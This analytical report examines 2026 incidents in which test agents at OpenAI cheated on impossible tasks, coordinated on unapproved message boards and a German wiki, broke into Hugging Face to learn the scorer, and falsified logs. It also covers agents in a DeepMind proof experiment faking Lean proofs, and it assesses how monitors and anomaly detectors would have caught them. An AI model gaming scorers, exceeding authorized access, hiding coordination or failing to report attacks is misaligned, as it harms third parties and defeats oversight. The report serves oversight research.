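In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had impossible tasks, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly because they hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

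Two reports from August reconstruct the events. One is by OpenAI. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, an AI safety research organisation, and one of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. Together the reports give this timeline:

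| Date | Who or what noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | None described |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to the test and a message board, but let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the server under the agents' traffic | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server and shut it down; testing resumed on 7 July |
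| By 13 July | Hugging Face had noticed intruders | It locked them out, and announced the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual identity-related requests | OpenAI stopped the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

The alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in began on 11 July. The responders correctly identified the source of the activity, so the failure was the decision to continue. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't understand in early July how important the agents' messages were. A more sensitive detector might only have added another alert about a problem staff had already seen.

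The alert on 19 July is the closest of these to an anomaly alarm, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether the tool compared the requests with past activity or checked them against a fixed rule. The alert also concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face the next day, when it discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same outside account. The two companies therefore had to combine their records to establish the link, nine days after the break-in began.

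### Counting the participants

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues 1,196 transcripts that a simple search had found to contain text identifying the main message board. The investigators had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read these and some supplied earlier, about 1,300 in all, and mark the agents that took part in the attack. It marked about 700. To check whether transcripts were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and another six to a likely author.

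OpenAI had first supplied a much less complete sample of about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. An investigator who had stopped there would have missed most of the participants.

Using a language model to read the transcripts also introduced errors. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself run about 5% of the agents in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them. When it searched for agents that had falsified their own records, it missed the agent that had started the message board. That search found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. Arora's figure of one agent in five for log tampering is closer to the share that expressed a clear interest in it. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' written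 reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people.

### When most of the group joins in

About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, so a pooled baseline computed from that group would have treated attacking as normal and staying out as unusual. This is an inference from the published counts, since nobody ran such a detector. Suppose the detector gives each agent a 1 for joining and a 0 for staying out. If a share p joins, the z-scores are

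joined: √((1 − p)/p)

stayed out: −√(p/(1 − p))

The result depends on which agents the operator includes in the comparison:

| Comparison group | Share that joined | z-score of an attacker | z-score of an agent that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 agents on the board | 58% | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| The 533 already active there before the attack | 90% | +0.3 | −3.0 |
| 20,000 launched agents, an assumed total | 3.5% | +5.3 | −0.2 |

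The share in the second row was slightly above 90%, so the usual threshold of three standard deviations would flag the agents that stayed out and none of the attackers. The lower figure of 58% partly reflects agents that stopped running before the attack began or arrived late. In the third row the attackers stand out because most of the launched agents never found the board. A pooled baseline needs a majority of non-attackers, and an operator could have had one only by comparing the board's users with agents outside it.

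The agents that stayed out of the attack were not necessarily honest either. They had used a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and most of the messages on it were about ways to cheat. A detector built to detect the attack would have to treat these agents as normal, while one built to detect unapproved communication should flag all 1,200 agents.

Comparing agents with others on the same task could also have hidden the misbehaviour. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An agent given an unsolved task would have had many misbehaving peers, so a baseline for that task might have made its conduct look ordinary. The operator would have needed a baseline from agents that were given an impossible task and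 reported that it was impossible.

### What the agents wrote down

The agents' written reasoning gave far more evidence of misbehavior than their position in the group did. Many noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). A monitor could have flagged that sentence without knowing what any other agent was doing.

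OpenAI had been monitoring such reasoning mainly in its internal coding work, not in research tests like this one. After the incident, it tried its automatic reviewer, a model that checks an agent's proposed actions, on some of the runs. It reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. That is encouraging, but the test covered runs already known to be bad, and OpenAI doesn't say what share of harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged.

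Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six of the other agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, and others that they had no way to do it. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part, but nobody at OpenAI learned of its decision.

### Thousands of edits on a quiet wiki

The agents on the German wiki, whose edit times Murtuza later analysed, left their messages in public. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) credits the discovery to Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who published their report on 4 September. The agents seem to have been taking a web research test that let them read the internet but not write to it. According to tbreak, they first managed to edit the wiki on 24 May, and their activity rose sharply in June.

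It is less clear who noticed first. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* puts the discovery in late August, three months after the first successful edit. But the site's moderator had clashed with the agents on its front page, so at least one person had seen the edits earlier, though their origin had not become public. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI kept quiet about the activity for weeks, which implies the company also knew before the researchers published.

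The number of participants is uncertain too. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct names that the agents had chosen for themselves. One agent could use several names, and two could choose the same one, so the number of agents could be higher or lower. Outsiders had only the wiki, whereas at Hugging Face, the investigators had OpenAI's transcripts and could count runs directly.

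If each name belonged to one agent, the average agent wrote about five posts in six weeks, which would hardly stand out in that agent's own record. But editing on the wiki as a whole rose to tens of thousands of times its earlier rate. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, followed by nearly 17,000 from the agents. A simple alarm comparing the site's activity with its own past could have gone off within the first day of heavy use, without any information about how the agents normally behaved.

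About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from IP addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud provider that OpenAI often uses. This supports the agents' claims about where they came from, though many other companies also rent computers from Azure. A fixed rule would have been simpler for OpenAI than comparing agents with any baseline. If the agents had permission only to read, any successful edit was a violation, regardless of what the other agents did.

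Once the first board was public, others were easier to find. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who began finding more sites within hours. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Von Arx's group soon had credible evidence of agents on 23 more. Such searches look for traces that resemble the first case, so they can miss agents that communicate differently.

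### Cheats and whistleblowers in the same group

In a Google DeepMind experiment, other agents were the first to notice cheating. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how the researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could post on a public board, send private messages, read accepted proofs in a shared library and report problems through a feedback channel. Their instructions prohibited cheating.

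A problem closed as soon as the automatic checker accepted a proof, so the agents were competing. After they had correctly solved 37 problems, one agent discovered that the checker could accept proofs that didn't establish the intended result. Others learned the trick from the shared library and private messages. It spread in about 27 minutes, and fake proofs closed the remaining 34 problems.

In Kumari's account, about nine agents exploited the flaw, and another five did so after first following the rules. About 24 became whistleblowers, and 62 never learned of the flaw. One whistleblower found the fake proofs after losing a difficult problem to a competitor. It warned other agents, filed bug reports and stopped working. Another tested the flaw to confirm it was real, then described it on the public board. The researchers hadn't asked the agents to police one another. Nobody was reading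 the feedback channel in real time, and the agents couldn't remove a fake proof or block a cheat.

A detector that looked for unusual agents could easily have confused the whistleblowers with the cheats. If it had flagged every agent that behaved differently from the 62 that carried on as before, it would have flagged 38 agents, 24 of which (63%) were trying to enforce the rules. The whistleblower that tested the flaw would have been especially hard to clear, because its records would have contained the same kind of fake proof as a cheat's.

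These differences arose even though all 100 agents had the same underlying model and the same general job. What each agent read during the run seems to have mattered a great deal, since most never came across the flaw. An operator therefore can't make honest agents behave alike just by giving them the same model. Because the agents shared a model, their 24 complaints weren't independent judgements, but here the researchers could examine the proofs to see whether the complaints were right.

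A better outcome check would have avoided the confusion. Several agents suggested comparing the theorem a submission proved with the one in the original problem. If that check worked as intended, it would expose each fake proof and the agent that submitted it, however unusual the honest agents were. It would also protect the group before the trick could spread, whereas a complaint could help only after somebody had read it.

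The feedback channel may have helped the whistleblowers in the mathematics experiment come forward. The agents at OpenAI had no obvious way to report the attack, and none did. But the two groups also had different incentives and different underlying models. In the mathematics experiment, each fake proof took a problem away from an honest competitor. On OpenAI's message board, agents shared discoveries that could help everyone with an impossible task, so few had a reason to object. To isolate the effect of the channel, researchers would have to run the same group with and without it.

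### Undetected cases and uncounted alarms

Incidents that became public are a poor sample of all incidents. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems, and anyone could read the wiki. Agents that coordinated on a private server and caused no visible damage would be less likely to come to public attention. Von Arx said of the agents' activity on other sites, "We have no idea how much is out there."

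The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly people search. The Indian Express reported that by early autumn OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of data and had told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. In one of these later cases, an Australian government website refused access to an agent collecting public figures on medical spending, and the agent tried another route. Arora argued that a monitor should treat a refusal followed by an attempt by another route as a warning sign. A monitor could apply this rule without comparing agents, but honest agents also try again when a page fails to load, and nobody has published how often the rule would flag them.

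The same gap affects every alert in the Hugging Face timeline. OpenAI describes the security alerts that turned out to matter, but not how many others its tools raised in those weeks. The decision to let the test continue on 27 June is hard to defend if there were only a few others, but if there were thousands, the responders may have had good reason to expect another harmless one.

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person. It returned ten cases, of which between three and six were real. If the wrong ones came from different transcripts, it wrongly flagged only about 0.3% to 0.5% of the transcripts. But because the behaviour was so rare, 40% to 70% of its flags were wrong.

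False alarms will cause more disruption as operators respond faster. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are called at any hour for the most serious alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work concerned. With 20,000 honest runs and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, they would have 100 such alerts to clear.
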